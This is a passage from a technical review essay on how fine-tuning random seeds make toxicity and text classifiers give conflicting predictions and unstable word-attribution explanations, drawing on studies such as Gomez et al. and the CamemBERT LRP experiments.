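The choice of test texts matters more. The published ToxiGen model is right about 83% of new ToxiGen texts but only 58% of DynaHate, 64% of Social Bias Frames and 68% of HateExplain. Labelling everything in DynaHate "not toxic" would be right about 56% of the time. Much of the overall figure thus comes from models that barely work on the texts they are labelling. Gomez and colleagues note that conflicts increase when a model is tested on texts that annotators labelled under another definition of toxicity. On WikiDetox, a collection of Wikipedia comments that forms part of the Jigsaw data, arbitrariness among all 20 Jigsaw models was 4.7% and pairwise disagreement was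 1.3%. The models may have seen many of these comments in training, so both figures would probably be higher for new comments. The most useful figure for a developer is probably the 28.6% arbitrariness on new ToxiGen texts, because these resemble the training data and the models label most of them correctly.

The conflicts were also more common for texts that target certain groups. Among the ToxiGen models, 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts received conflicting labels, compared with about 30% of misogynist or misandrist texts. The gap was wider for the Jigsaw models, which gave conflicting labels to racist texts more than twice as often as to misogynist or misandrist ones. (An earlier passage in the paper gives 38% for texts about race and 20% for misogynist or misandrist texts, which does not match these results.)

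Gomez and colleagues consider any such difference discriminatory. However, the comparison pools four collections that differ in difficulty and may cover the groups in different proportions, which may explain part of the gap. Gomez and colleagues also found conflicts on texts that every annotator had labeled the same way, so disagreement among annotators does not explain all of the conflicts.

### Why the two measures diverge

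Suppose that each model has a 5% chance of giving a text the less common label, independently of the other models. Two models then conflict with a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. For M models to show no conflict, all of them must give the same label, so the chance of at least one conflict is

1 − 0.95^M − 0.05^M

| Number of models | Expected pairwise disagreement | Expected arbitrariness |
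|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 64.2% |
| 35 | 9.5% | 83.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.4% |

The models in the last row are no less reliable than those in the first. Adding a model can create conflicts but cannot remove them, so arbitrariness never falls as the number of models grows, while the expected pairwise disagreement stays the same. A value for arbitrariness therefore means little unless the number of models is also given. The ToxiGen models' arbitrariness is 1.4 times that of the Jigsaw models, but their pairwise disagreement is only 1.2 times as high. Some of the difference in arbitrariness may be due to there being about twice as many ToxiGen models.

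Real conflicts are also spread much less evenly across texts than in this example. If every text had the same chance of receiving a minority label, a pairwise disagreement of 8.3% would imply an arbitrariness of about 79% for 35 models. The measured value was 34.2%, so all 35 models agreed on nearly two thirds of the texts.

The two numbers together show how the models typically divided on the other third. Texts on which all the models agree add nothing to D, so the average pairwise disagreement on the contested texts alone is D/A, which is 0.083/0.342 or about 0.243. If all the contested texts had the same split, k would satisfy

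2k(35 − k) / (35 × 34) = 0.243

The solution is about 4.8 models out of 35, a split of roughly 14% to 86%. Gomez and colleagues report the same split. The equivalent calculation for the Jigsaw models gives about 16% to 84%.

Gomez and colleagues compare the models to judges and conclude that in 34% of cases the judge flips a coin. With a fair coin, half of all model pairs would disagree on each contested text, and overall pairwise disagreement would be about 17%, more than twice the measured value. The splits surely vary from text to text, so some texts may be close to a fair coin toss. But even if every other contested text had just one dissenting model, at most about 41% of the contested texts, or one in seven of all texts, could be split 17 to 18.

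Most models therefore agree on the label of a typical contested text. This does not refute the paper's legal argument, which applies to any randomness, however small. But it matters to a developer considering a majority vote, because if 86% of models agree on a text's label, a vote among many models will nearly always produce that label.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Toxicity classifiers are not unusual in this respect. In the published version of *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) used ten seeds on twelve standard language tasks. They compared a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (about 350 million weights) with a Llama 3.2 model (3.2 billion weights) trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, here about 2.3 million. The paper labels its measure of spread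 "variance", but the formula gives a standard deviation.

| Task | RoBERTa: standard deviation of accuracy | RoBERTa: pairwise disagreement | Llama: standard deviation of accuracy | Llama: pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 0.06 | 4.4% | 0.09 | 3.4% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 0.89 | 7.1% | 0.56 | 9.7% |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | 2.77 | 19.6% | 1.58 | 14.1% |
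| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 7.35 | 13.2% | 1.62 | 18.9% |
| COPA (causal reasoning) | 16.83 | 35.1% | 5.17 | 13.2% |

The larger model's average score varied less on ten of the twelve tasks. Its answers to single questions were more consistent on eight tasks and less consistent on four. On BoolQ, the standard deviation of the average score fell by more than three quarters, while the share of conflicting answers rose by almost half. Bui and colleagues conclude that using LoRA with a modern model reduces variation in the average but does little to make single predictions more consistent. Their experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of LoRA, because both changed together. Accuracy also differed between the models. On BoolQ it was 83% for RoBERTa and 72% for Llama, and a higher error rate allows more conflicting answers between retrained copies.

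They also checked whether the amount of training data had an effect. Tasks with more examples tended to have more consistent answers, but the correlation was only 0.43, which could easily be chance with about a dozen tasks.

### The case that the variation is harmless

Jordan's finding that "lucky" seeds are lucky mainly on particular test examples supports a more relaxed view of seeds. To estimate the true variation in quality, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples, Jordan takes the measured variance of test accuracy and subtracts the part that independent errors would produce:

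σ² ≈ Var(test accuracy) − (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

As before, εᵢ is the share of runs that get example i wrong and n is the number of test examples. (The exact estimate multiplies the result by n/(n − 1), which is very close to 1.)

Jordan fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase task. For the base version, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated true variation was only 0.21. The 15% of seeds that scored best on one set of examples beat the average by 0.09 points on another set, so a developer who trains this model many times and keeps the best run gains almost nothing. For the large version, the measured standard deviation was 2.24 points and the estimated true one was 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. Jordan attributes this to unstable training, with test accuracies that could differ by more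 than 15 points between runs.

For ordinary training runs, then, Jordan's conclusion is that all seeds give nearly equally good models. This is compatible with a great deal of conflict over single texts. When there are two labels, two models disagree on a text if exactly one of them gets it wrong, which has a probability of 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). The noise term in Jordan's formula is therefore D/(2n), and if there is no true variation in quality, the standard deviation of test accuracy is

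√(D / 2n)

With a pairwise disagreement of 8% and 10,000 test texts, this is 0.2 percentage points. Every seed would give almost the same accuracy, but each change of seed would change the predicted labels of about 800 texts.

This explains much of the contrast in the results of Bui and colleagues. Accuracy on QQP looks so steady largely because the standard validation set is big, with 40,430 question pairs. For RoBERTa's disagreement of 4.4%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.07 points, and they measured 0.06. MRPC's validation set has only 408 sentence pairs, for which the formula gives 0.93 points and they measured 0.89.

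Independent errors also mean that no seed is right for everyone. Only 36.2% of Jordan's networks classified the test image above correctly, while 60.7% classified a second one correctly. If the errors were independent, 22.0% of the networks should have classified both correctly, and 21.8% did. Choosing the seed with the highest test accuracy therefore can't make a website's decisions about individual comments depend less on luck.

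Jordan also cites earlier work finding that two independently trained networks disagree on about as many inputs as each gets wrong. The fine-tuned text classifiers disagree less. The ToxiGen models misclassified about 15% of new ToxiGen texts on average, but their pairwise disagreement was 6.8%. RoBERTa misclassified 8% of QQP, with a pairwise disagreement of 4.4%. These models must share many of their errors, perhaps because they start from the same pretrained weights. Comparing models trained with different seeds therefore reveals only some of the texts that a classifier gets wrong.

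Jordan's reassurance applies to test examples from the same source as the training data. He trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated that the true standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Three of the four collections that Gomez and colleagues used were out-of-distribution for the ToxiGen models. On such texts, models trained with different seeds may differ in overall quality, as well as make conflicting predictions that cancel out in the average.

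### Models with billions of weights

There are few counts of conflicting predictions for larger models, mainly because each additional training run is expensive. The clearest comes from Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*. They fine-tuned a model with 8.3 billion weights to decide which of three statements about an image is true, using a form of LoRA that compresses the original weights. They trained it on four amounts of data, with three new seeds for each. Each model got about 40 of the 1,000 test items wrong, and models that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 items. For the three amounts of data that they analysed this way, 23 to 27 of the errors were common to all three seeds.

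Retraining with the new seeds also overturned one of their own results. With a single seed, increasing the training data from 2,000 to 2,600 items had seemed to cut the error rate from 4.9% to 3.5%. Averaged over the three new seeds, the error rate was 4.0% with 2,000 items and 4.1% with 2,600.

Other large models show the same small variation in average accuracy. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points over three seeds for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. For a smaller model, it reports that three runs with the same seed differed as much as six with different seeds. The likely reason is that arithmetic on graphics cards can vary between runs, and the training program did not suppress this variation. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found the same problem in individual predictions. A LoRA-trained classifier for unsafe prompts changed its label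 on 132 of 1,709 test texts (7.7%) after retraining with the same seed, whereas a fully fine-tuned classifier reproduced its earlier outputs exactly. Some of the variation that researchers attribute to seeds may therefore occur even when the seed stays the same.

Bad labels can make a large model's training much less predictable. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes three runs of Llama 2, each with a different seed, on data in which 40% of the labels had been flipped. One run lost no accuracy, another lost 11%, and the third failed completely. Subjective labels differ from flipped ones because annotators usually disagree for reasons related to the text, but the result is still a reason not to assume that large models are stable whatever the quality of their labels.

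A model's confidence is an unreliable guide to which predictions would stay the same after retraining. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned language models to classify rows of tables, such as credit records, written out as text. They also trained some on points in a plane, changing only the seed, to see what the models had learned. The area that each model assigned to one label contained irregular patches of the other, and these patches appeared in different places for each seed, even far from the boundary, where a model should be confident.

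Unlike the ToxiGen experiment, which used a model with 355 million weights, none of these experiments combines a model of that size with subjective labels and dozens of seeds. Hoque and Hossain found low disagreement on a task with settled answers and high accuracy, so their result gives little idea of how much retrained toxicity classifiers of the same size would disagree.

### Seeds compared with a new sample of training data

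A classifier's predictions can vary with the training examples collected as well as with the random seed. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured the two effects separately. In one condition they kept the training data fixed and retrained each model 100 times with different seeds, and in the other they drew a new training sample each time. They compared the predicted risks for the same 10,000 people.

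For each person, they recorded the width of the range containing the middle 95% of the 100 predictions. They also counted how often two models' predictions fell on opposite sides of a decision threshold, which is the same quantity as the pairwise disagreement dᵢ. They used logistic regressions with 6 to 21 weights and neural networks with up to about 34,000, all trained on tables of numbers. These models are tiny compared with language models.

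The table shows the average width for simulated people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, when the training sample had 500 cases.

| Model | New seed, same data | New sample of data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact method | 0.000 | 0.260 |
| Logistic regression, random batches | 0.083 | 0.240 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.107 | 0.389 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.137 | 0.491 |

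The theory of convex training predicts the zero in the first row. With random batches, training ends near, but not exactly at, the single best solution, so the result depends slightly on the seed.

In Miller and Blume's figures for 500 cases, the spread from seeds is less than a third of the spread from new data, so the figures only weakly support their description of the two effects as comparable for neural networks. With ten times as many cases, the spread from new data falls to 0.154 for the larger network, so the seed may matter relatively more when data is plentiful. Pecher and colleagues also scored text classifiers as more sensitive to the choice of which texts to label than to the initial weights or the data order. A developer who measures only the effect of seeds will probably underestimate how much a decision depends on chance.

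Miller and Blume also used real data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. About 7% of the patients died, and the decision threshold was also about 7%. The neural networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but those patients usually stayed above the threshold whatever the seed. The decisions changed mainly for patients whose predicted risk was close to 7%. A moderation system that removes comments above a certain toxicity score should behave similarly, because even a large change in a score affects the decision only if the score crosses the threshold.

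### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

Gomez and colleagues argue that a platform that used such classifiers would violate people's rights. They rely on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties, which permits restrictions on expression only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting the rights of others. If a different seed would have left a comment up, they argue, its removal does not follow from a rule and is therefore a violation, even if it is legally correct. The person who wrote the comment also has no way to discover the problem, because examining the one model in use will not show what other seeds would have done. Gomez and colleagues concede that the treaty binds states and does not directly bind companies, but point out that platform laws and United Nations guidelines apply similar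 principles to businesses.

Their comparison with a judge has a weakness besides the weighting of the coin. A judge who tosses a coin in every case may treat identical cases differently, whereas a trained classifier normally gives identical comments the same label, because chance enters only when the developer trains it. The classifier is more like a court that picks its rulebook at random and then applies it consistently. Whether this is still objectionable depends on whether people are owed a reason for the rule itself or only its equal application. Gomez and colleagues think people are owed a reason, and add that sparing one author by luck does not make up for wrongly silencing another.

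Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), take a narrower view of when arbitrariness is wrong. They argue that an arbitrary decision is not generally a moral wrong to the person it affects. Arbitrariness becomes a serious concern when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built from the same data, and so arbitrarily shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities.

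The two views can lead to different conclusions about seeds. Suppose 14% of seeds would label a comment toxic, and its author posts it on ten websites. If all ten sites use the same model, there is a 14% chance that all of them remove the comment and an 86% chance that none do. If each site trains its own model with a different seed, the chance that all ten remove it is almost zero, but the chance that at least one does is 78%. The expected number of removals is 1.4 in both cases. Under Creel and Hellman's argument, separate models are better because the author can still be heard on other sites. For Gomez and colleagues, the removals are arbitrary in both cases.

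Many websites could realistically share one classifier. Gomez and colleagues chose their two toxicity classifiers from eight that had each been downloaded more than 3,000 times, although downloads don't show how many websites rely on them. Training with separate seeds would help only with comments that the resulting models classify differently. If a quirk in the labels leads every model to treat a harmless phrase as toxic, people who use that phrase will be shut out of every site that relies on one of the models, and both arbitrariness and pairwise disagreement will be zero for their comments.

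## Comparing the words that retrained models rely on

Retrained models that give a text the same label may still rely on different words in it. Counting conflicting predictions would not reveal such differences. To look for them, researchers score each word with an attribution method and compare the scores across seeds.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation step by step

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until all of it has reached the words. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

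Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and R is relevance. For each unit j the fractions add up to 1, so no relevance is lost when it is passed back to the previous layer.

Suppose a toxicity classifier with two hidden units reads "you damn fool", with an input of 1 for each word. Unit A adds 1 for "you" and 3 for "damn", which makes 4. Unit B adds 1 for "you" and 1 for "fool", which makes 2. The output score is 1.5A + B, or 6 + 2 = 8, so LRP gives A a relevance of 6 and B a relevance of 2. Three quarters of A's input came from "damn", so LRP assigns 4.5 of A's relevance to "damn" and 1.5 to "you". It splits B's relevance evenly between "you" and "fool".

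Suppose another seed produces the same hidden units but an output of 0.5A + 3B. The score is again 8, but the words receive different shares of it.

| Word | Relevance in model 1 | Relevance in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| you | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 |
| damn | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| fool | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The usual way to compare two such columns is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Here it is −0.78. The scores also reflect a real difference between the models, because deleting "damn" lowers model 1's score by 4.5 and model 2's by only 1.5.

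LRP is less straightforward in models like BERT, whose attention layers mix information between words and need additional rules. Chefer, Gur and Wolf designed a version of LRP for such models that also uses gradients, and the French-language studies below use it.

### CamemBERT trained with 200 seeds

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CamemBERT 200 times, changing only the seed, which controlled all three sources of randomness in fine-tuning. CamemBERT is a French relative of RoBERTa with 110 million weights. It was trained to tell news articles from opinion pieces on the website of RTBF, the French-speaking Belgian public broadcaster. The data consisted of 8,000 articles for training, 1,000 for choosing the training settings and 1,000 for testing, half of them from each class. The labels came from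 the authors or the broadcaster, not from a vote among annotators.

Test accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. Bogaert and colleagues then found sets of 100 equivalent models, meaning models whose accuracies did not differ significantly. They compared LRP scores only for texts that all the models labelled the same way.

Bogaert and colleagues measured agreement on two short news texts, of 49 and 51 tokens (words and punctuation marks). For each text, they joined half of the models' explanations end to end into one list of scores, did the same with the other half, and correlated the two lists. The resulting correlation is close to the average correlation between pairs of models. For all 200 models, it was 0.15 for the first text (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.21) and 0.39 for the second (0.34 to 0.45). Agreement was weak on both texts and differed a lot between them. Two texts are too few to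 estimate how much explanations vary in general, and they call this part of their analysis informal.

They also printed attention maps, in which darker shading marks words with higher scores, for a news passage about a motion from the Socialist opposition. The maps for seeds 1 and 2 look much alike. The dark words are mostly structural: punctuation, quotation marks, conjunctions such as *que* ("that") and *et* ("and"), and the first words of clauses. In the map for seed 3, the dark words are mainly nouns for political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". All three models correctly labelled the passage as news, but a reader would conclude from the first map alone that the model judges by style, and from the third alone that it judges by subject.

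The explanations have more in common when they are averaged over many articles. Bogaert and colleagues took ten of the equivalent models, averaged each token's score over all 1,000 test articles, and kept the tokens that were among the top hundred for at least five of the ten models. The list for news has many reporting verbs ("specified", "indicated", "affirmed") and days of the week. The list for opinion includes "disaster", "in short", "imagine" and the exclamation mark. Many of the models evidently rely on some of the same cues, even if they weight them differently in any one text.

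### Whether the models were equally accurate

The claim that these models differ only in their explanations depends on the test for equivalence. If a and b are the highest and lowest accuracies in a set of models, and n is the number of test texts, Bogaert and colleagues compute

z = |a − b| / √( p(1 − p) / n ), where p = (a + b)/2

They treat the difference as significant if z is above 1.96, which means a one-sided p-value below 0.025. They apply this test to the models whose accuracies are closest and to the most accurate models. The table compares their reported p-values with values recomputed from their formula, using n = 1,000.

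| Set of models | Accuracy range | Recomputed z | Recomputed p | Printed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 93.1–96.6% | 5.01 | 0.00000028 | 0.00000028 |
| 150 closest | 94.5–95.9% | 2.07 | 0.0192 | 0.0191 |
| 100 closest | 95.0–95.7% | 1.05 | 0.1466 | 0.1466 |
| 50 closest | 95.3–95.6% | 0.46 | 0.3245 | 0.3245 |
| 150 most accurate | 95.0–96.6% | 2.52 | 0.0058 | 0.0860 |
| 100 most accurate | 95.4–96.6% | 1.94 | 0.0264 | 0.3227 |
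| 50 most accurate | 95.7–96.6% | 1.48 | 0.0695 | 0.5616 |

Recalculating reproduces the rows for the closest models, apart from rounding, but not the rows for the most accurate models. The printed 0.5616 can't be right, because a one-sided p-value for a z that is never negative cannot exceed 0.5. With the recomputed values, the 150 most accurate models no longer count as equivalent. The 100 most accurate still do, but would not if the best model had given one more correct answer.

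The formula itself has a problem too. It lacks a factor of 2 that the standard test for two separate samples has under the square root, which makes z too large by a factor of about 1.4. And the samples are not separate, since every model labelled the same 1,000 texts. Texts that both models get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which model is better. A paired test, such as McNemar's, therefore uses only the texts that exactly one of the two models gets right. If there are d of these, and one model is right about 12 more texts than the other, as the best of the 100 most accurate models is compared with the worst, then

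z = 12 / √d

This exceeds 1.96 if d is 37 or less, but Bogaert and colleagues do not report d. The fine-tuned classifiers in the earlier counts disagreed on about half as many texts as each got wrong. The same ratio here would make d about 20 and z about 2.7, so a paired test would find a significant difference where the published test finds none.

However, neither test is suitable for comparing the best model with the worst, and the tests of Dodge and colleagues have the same weakness. If each pair among 100 equally good models disagrees on 2% of the texts, the best model will score about 1.6 points higher than the worst on average, and a paired test of those two would wrongly indicate a difference in quality.

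Whether models count as equivalent also depends on the size of the test set. At an accuracy of 96%, the published formula allows a gap of 3.8 points with 100 test texts, 1.2 points with 1,000 and 0.4 points with 10,000. Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that researchers can always train more models until enough of them pass, so a larger test set only means more training. Another solution is to fix an acceptable gap in advance, as in the definition of the Rashomon set.

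The choice of models hardly affects the main result. For every set of models in the table, the correlation is between 0.12 and 0.18 for the first text and between 0.34 and 0.47 for the second. Even the narrowest set, 50 models with accuracies within 0.3 points of one another, has correlations of only 0.12 and 0.34, so differences in accuracy cannot explain why the explanations agree so little.

### Correlation with the mean explanation

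Later papers from the same research group report a different measure, the "mean correlation with mean explanation". In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert arrange the scores for a text in a matrix with one row per seed and one column per word. They correlate each row with an average of other rows, then average the results. The simplest version uses the average of all the other rows, so 100 seeds require 100 correlations, whereas comparing every pair requires 4,950.

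Here is an invented matrix for three seeds and four words.

| | that | and | parties | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Seed 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Seed 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.8 between seeds 1 and 2, 0.6 between seeds 1 and 3, and 0 between seeds 2 and 3, so the pairwise average is 0.47. The new metric correlates each seed with the average of the other two. The average of seeds 2 and 3 is (3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5), which correlates with seed 1 at 0.99. The same calculation gives 0.45 for seed 2 and 0.32 for seed 3. The mean of the three is 0.58, which is higher than 0.47 even though both metrics use the same explanations.

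The new metric is higher because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each seed. If every pair of explanations has the same correlation r, and all the explanations are scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then the covariance between one explanation and the average of k others is r. The variance of that average is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The correlation is therefore

r / √( (1 + (k − 1)r) / k )

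As k grows, this approaches √r. With 100 models (k = 99), the original study's 0.15 and 0.39 correspond to about 0.38 and 0.62. A reader who compares the older figures with the newer ones without converting them will think the explanations have become much more stable.

Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, applied the metric to ten new excerpts of 69 to 129 tokens each and 100 newly trained CamemBERT models. With all the words included, values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. By the square-root rule, these values correspond to pairwise correlations of roughly 0.36 to 0.64 for news and 0.16 to 0.25 for opinion. The low agreement in the original study therefore extends beyond its two texts, although the value for the first, a news text, is well below the later range for news. Agreement was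 lower still when Bogaert and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring word of each explanation, which matters because a person looking at an explanation is most likely to notice the top few words.

The metric does not distinguish disagreement among all the seeds from a split into two groups. If half the seeds share one explanation and the other half share another that is unrelated to it, the metric gives about 0.71, the same as when every pair of seeds correlates at 0.5. The 2026 study found no clear clusters when it plotted the explanations so that similar ones lay close together, although the three attention maps had suggested a split between models that depend on style and models that depend on subject.

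### Other attribution methods and images

Madhyastha and Jain (2019) found the same problem before the LRP studies of CamemBERT. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, they trained two older kinds of text classifier, convolutional and recurrent networks, with ten seeds each. They explained the predictions using attention weights, gradients, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one text. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds.

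Results for BERT vary widely between studies. In *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, Wu and Ong (2021) fine-tuned BERT with only two seeds on each of four collections of reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. LRP scores from the two runs had correlations of 0.79 to 0.89, far above the figures for CamemBERT. Wu and Ong did not check that the two models were equally accurate or gave the same labels. This probably doesn't explain the high correlations, since including texts on which the models disagree should lower them. The task may explain them better, because words like "repetitive" and "hilarious" are strong cues to sentiment. But the two studies also used different versions of LRP, so the effect of the task remains uncertain.

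*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) also suggests that tasks with clearer cues lead to more stable explanations. Loncour and colleagues fine-tuned 200 models to distinguish astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts and 200 to distinguish news from opinion. Explanations were significantly more stable for the abstracts. They attribute this to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary, which the models classified with 99.8% accuracy, compared with about 96% for the press articles. But the abstracts were also shorter and in English, so the models fine-tuned on them were based on RoBERTa instead of CamemBERT.

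Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested four pretrained models on four datasets in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. For each text, they took the highest-scoring quarter of the words under each of two seeds and measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They made the same comparison between a trained classifier and one whose output layers still had random weights. The table gives averages over all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

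| Attribution method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (effect of a tiny change to a word's representation) | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients (gradients summed on a path from a blank input) | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP (effect of hiding different subsets of words) | 65% | 29% |

A Jaccard similarity of 65% means that the two sets of top words share about 79% of their members, which is fairly high agreement. But the last column shows that with the three gradient methods, a trained classifier agrees about as well with an untrained one as with another trained one. Much of the agreement must therefore come from the shared pretrained network and the text itself, and that part is not evidence that two classifiers learned the same pattern from the labels. Only SHAP clearly separates the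 trained models from the untrained ones.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, found unstable explanations for image classifiers. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays. To compare two models, they trained a simple classifier to guess which of them a given explanation came from. If M is the accuracy of the guesses, the consistency of the two models is

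C = 1 − 2|M − 0.5|

Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess at random which model produced an explanation, and 0 if it is always right. For SHAP explanations of the X-ray models, average consistency across seeds was 0.33, so the classifier identified the right model about 83% of the time. For ordinary networks trained on digits, consistency was between 0 and 0.07. The X-ray explanations differed both in the background and in medically relevant areas such as the heart and lungs.

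These numbers can't be compared with correlations. A classifier can learn to recognise a model from small but regular differences in its explanations, so two models may have a consistency near 0 even if their explanations look almost the same. Watson and colleagues chose the measure because it detects such differences. Their results are strong evidence that explanations change with the seed, but only weak evidence of how much.

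### Whether differing scores mean differing patterns

Attribution scores are only estimates. Bogaert and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that scoring words one by one is too simple for a model that combines many features, and that this could make the explanations more sensitive to the seed. If so, the retrained models may differ less than their explanations do.

LRP is deterministic, so the same model and text always produce the same scores. This rules out a source of variation in methods such as LIME, which tests random changes to the text and may give different scores each time. But it does not answer the objection, because a fixed procedure can still misrepresent two models in different ways.

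A small example shows how. Let x₁ be 1 if a comment contains "damn" and 0 if not, and let x₂ be the same for "you". One network outputs x₁. Another has two hidden units and outputs

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The two networks give the same output for all four combinations of the words, but their LRP explanations differ when both words are present. In the first network, LRP assigns all the relevance to "damn". The second network outputs 1 through its second hidden unit if only "damn" is present, and through its first if both words are. Both words contribute equally to that first unit, which is the only one active when they appear together, so LRP gives them equal scores.

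Networks that have learned different patterns can also have identical explanations. For example, one network may assign a label only when two words are both present, while another assigns it when either is present. In a text with both words, each network's explanation may divide the relevance equally between them, even though deleting one word would change the label only in the first network.

Loncour and colleagues tested how LRP behaves when the right explanation is known. They made 10,000 ten-word sentences, each containing either "John" or "James", and the name alone determined the label. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with 200 seeds and compared 100 models that were all 100% accurate. The models' explanations had an average correlation close to 1 with the mean explanation, and only the name received a high score. Shuffling the words of the sentences lowered the correlation slightly. LRP can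 therefore produce stable scores across retrained transformers, but this test is easy because any reasonable method should find a single word that carries all the information.

In a second version, they replaced "James" with a random word, so that the label depended only on whether "John" was present. For sentences without "John", the correlation fell to about 0.7, or roughly 0.5 between pairs of models. The models must all have learned much the same rule, since nothing else predicted the label. But LRP can score only words that are in the text, and it spread the relevance over words that did not matter, differently for each seed. At least in this case, the explanations exaggerate the differences between the models.

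Many real texts may be like this, since a comment can be non-toxic simply because it contains no insult. But the 2026 CamemBERT study found explanations of news to be more stable than explanations of opinion, even though the absence of opinion markers could identify news. A missing cue is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the instability.

The choice of method also affects how much retrained models appear to differ. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced ALTI, which estimates how much each word contributes to the others in every layer and multiplies these contributions through the network. In a test with ten fine-tuned BERT models, its explanations were more robust than those of gradient methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that leading methods often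 disagree even about a single fixed model. The apparent difference also depends on the unit of text. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences instead of words, and in one comparison the top quarter of the sentences was identical for two differently initialised models in 53% of cases. Sentence scores were more stable in most of its tests, but not all, and part of the gain must come from having fewer sentences than words to rank. A correlation of 0.15 therefore depends on the method and the unit of text as well as on the models.

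Watson and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes from the models. They note that explanations of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, had a consistency of 0.94 across seeds. But training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so retraining returns practically the same model, and any dependable method will then give practically the same explanation. The high consistency is therefore little evidence about whether two different networks have learned different patterns. Watson and colleagues also computed standard measures of explanation quality and found that they correlated only weakly with consistency. They conclude that if the explanations are faithful to the models, the inconsistency must come from the models, but the objection disputes that the explanations are faithful.

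Bogaert and colleagues made a more useful comparison with CamemBERT. They trained one group of 100 models in the usual way and another with the pretrained network frozen, so that only the output layers changed. They looked at the seven highest-scoring words in a 51-word text. Only ten different words appeared in the top seven across all the frozen models, whereas most of the words in the text appeared there across the fully fine-tuned models. The method and the text were the same for both groups, so most of the instability must arise from what fine-tuning does to the pretrained network. Fine-tuning might still change how a model computes its prediction more than the pattern it learns, as in the example of the two networks with the same output.

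In the 2026 study by Bogaert and colleagues, 43 of the 100 models labelled one excerpt opinion and 57 labelled it news. The most prominent word in the explanations for opinion was *raison*, from a French phrase meaning "to be right". In the explanations for news, it was the main verb of the excerpt's only quoted sentence, and the two groups shared almost no high-scoring words. This suggests that LRP picks up cues that affect the models' choices. However, LRP explains whichever label a model chose, so the top words would probably have differed even if all 100 models had weighed the evidence in almost the same way but fallen on different sides of the decision boundary.

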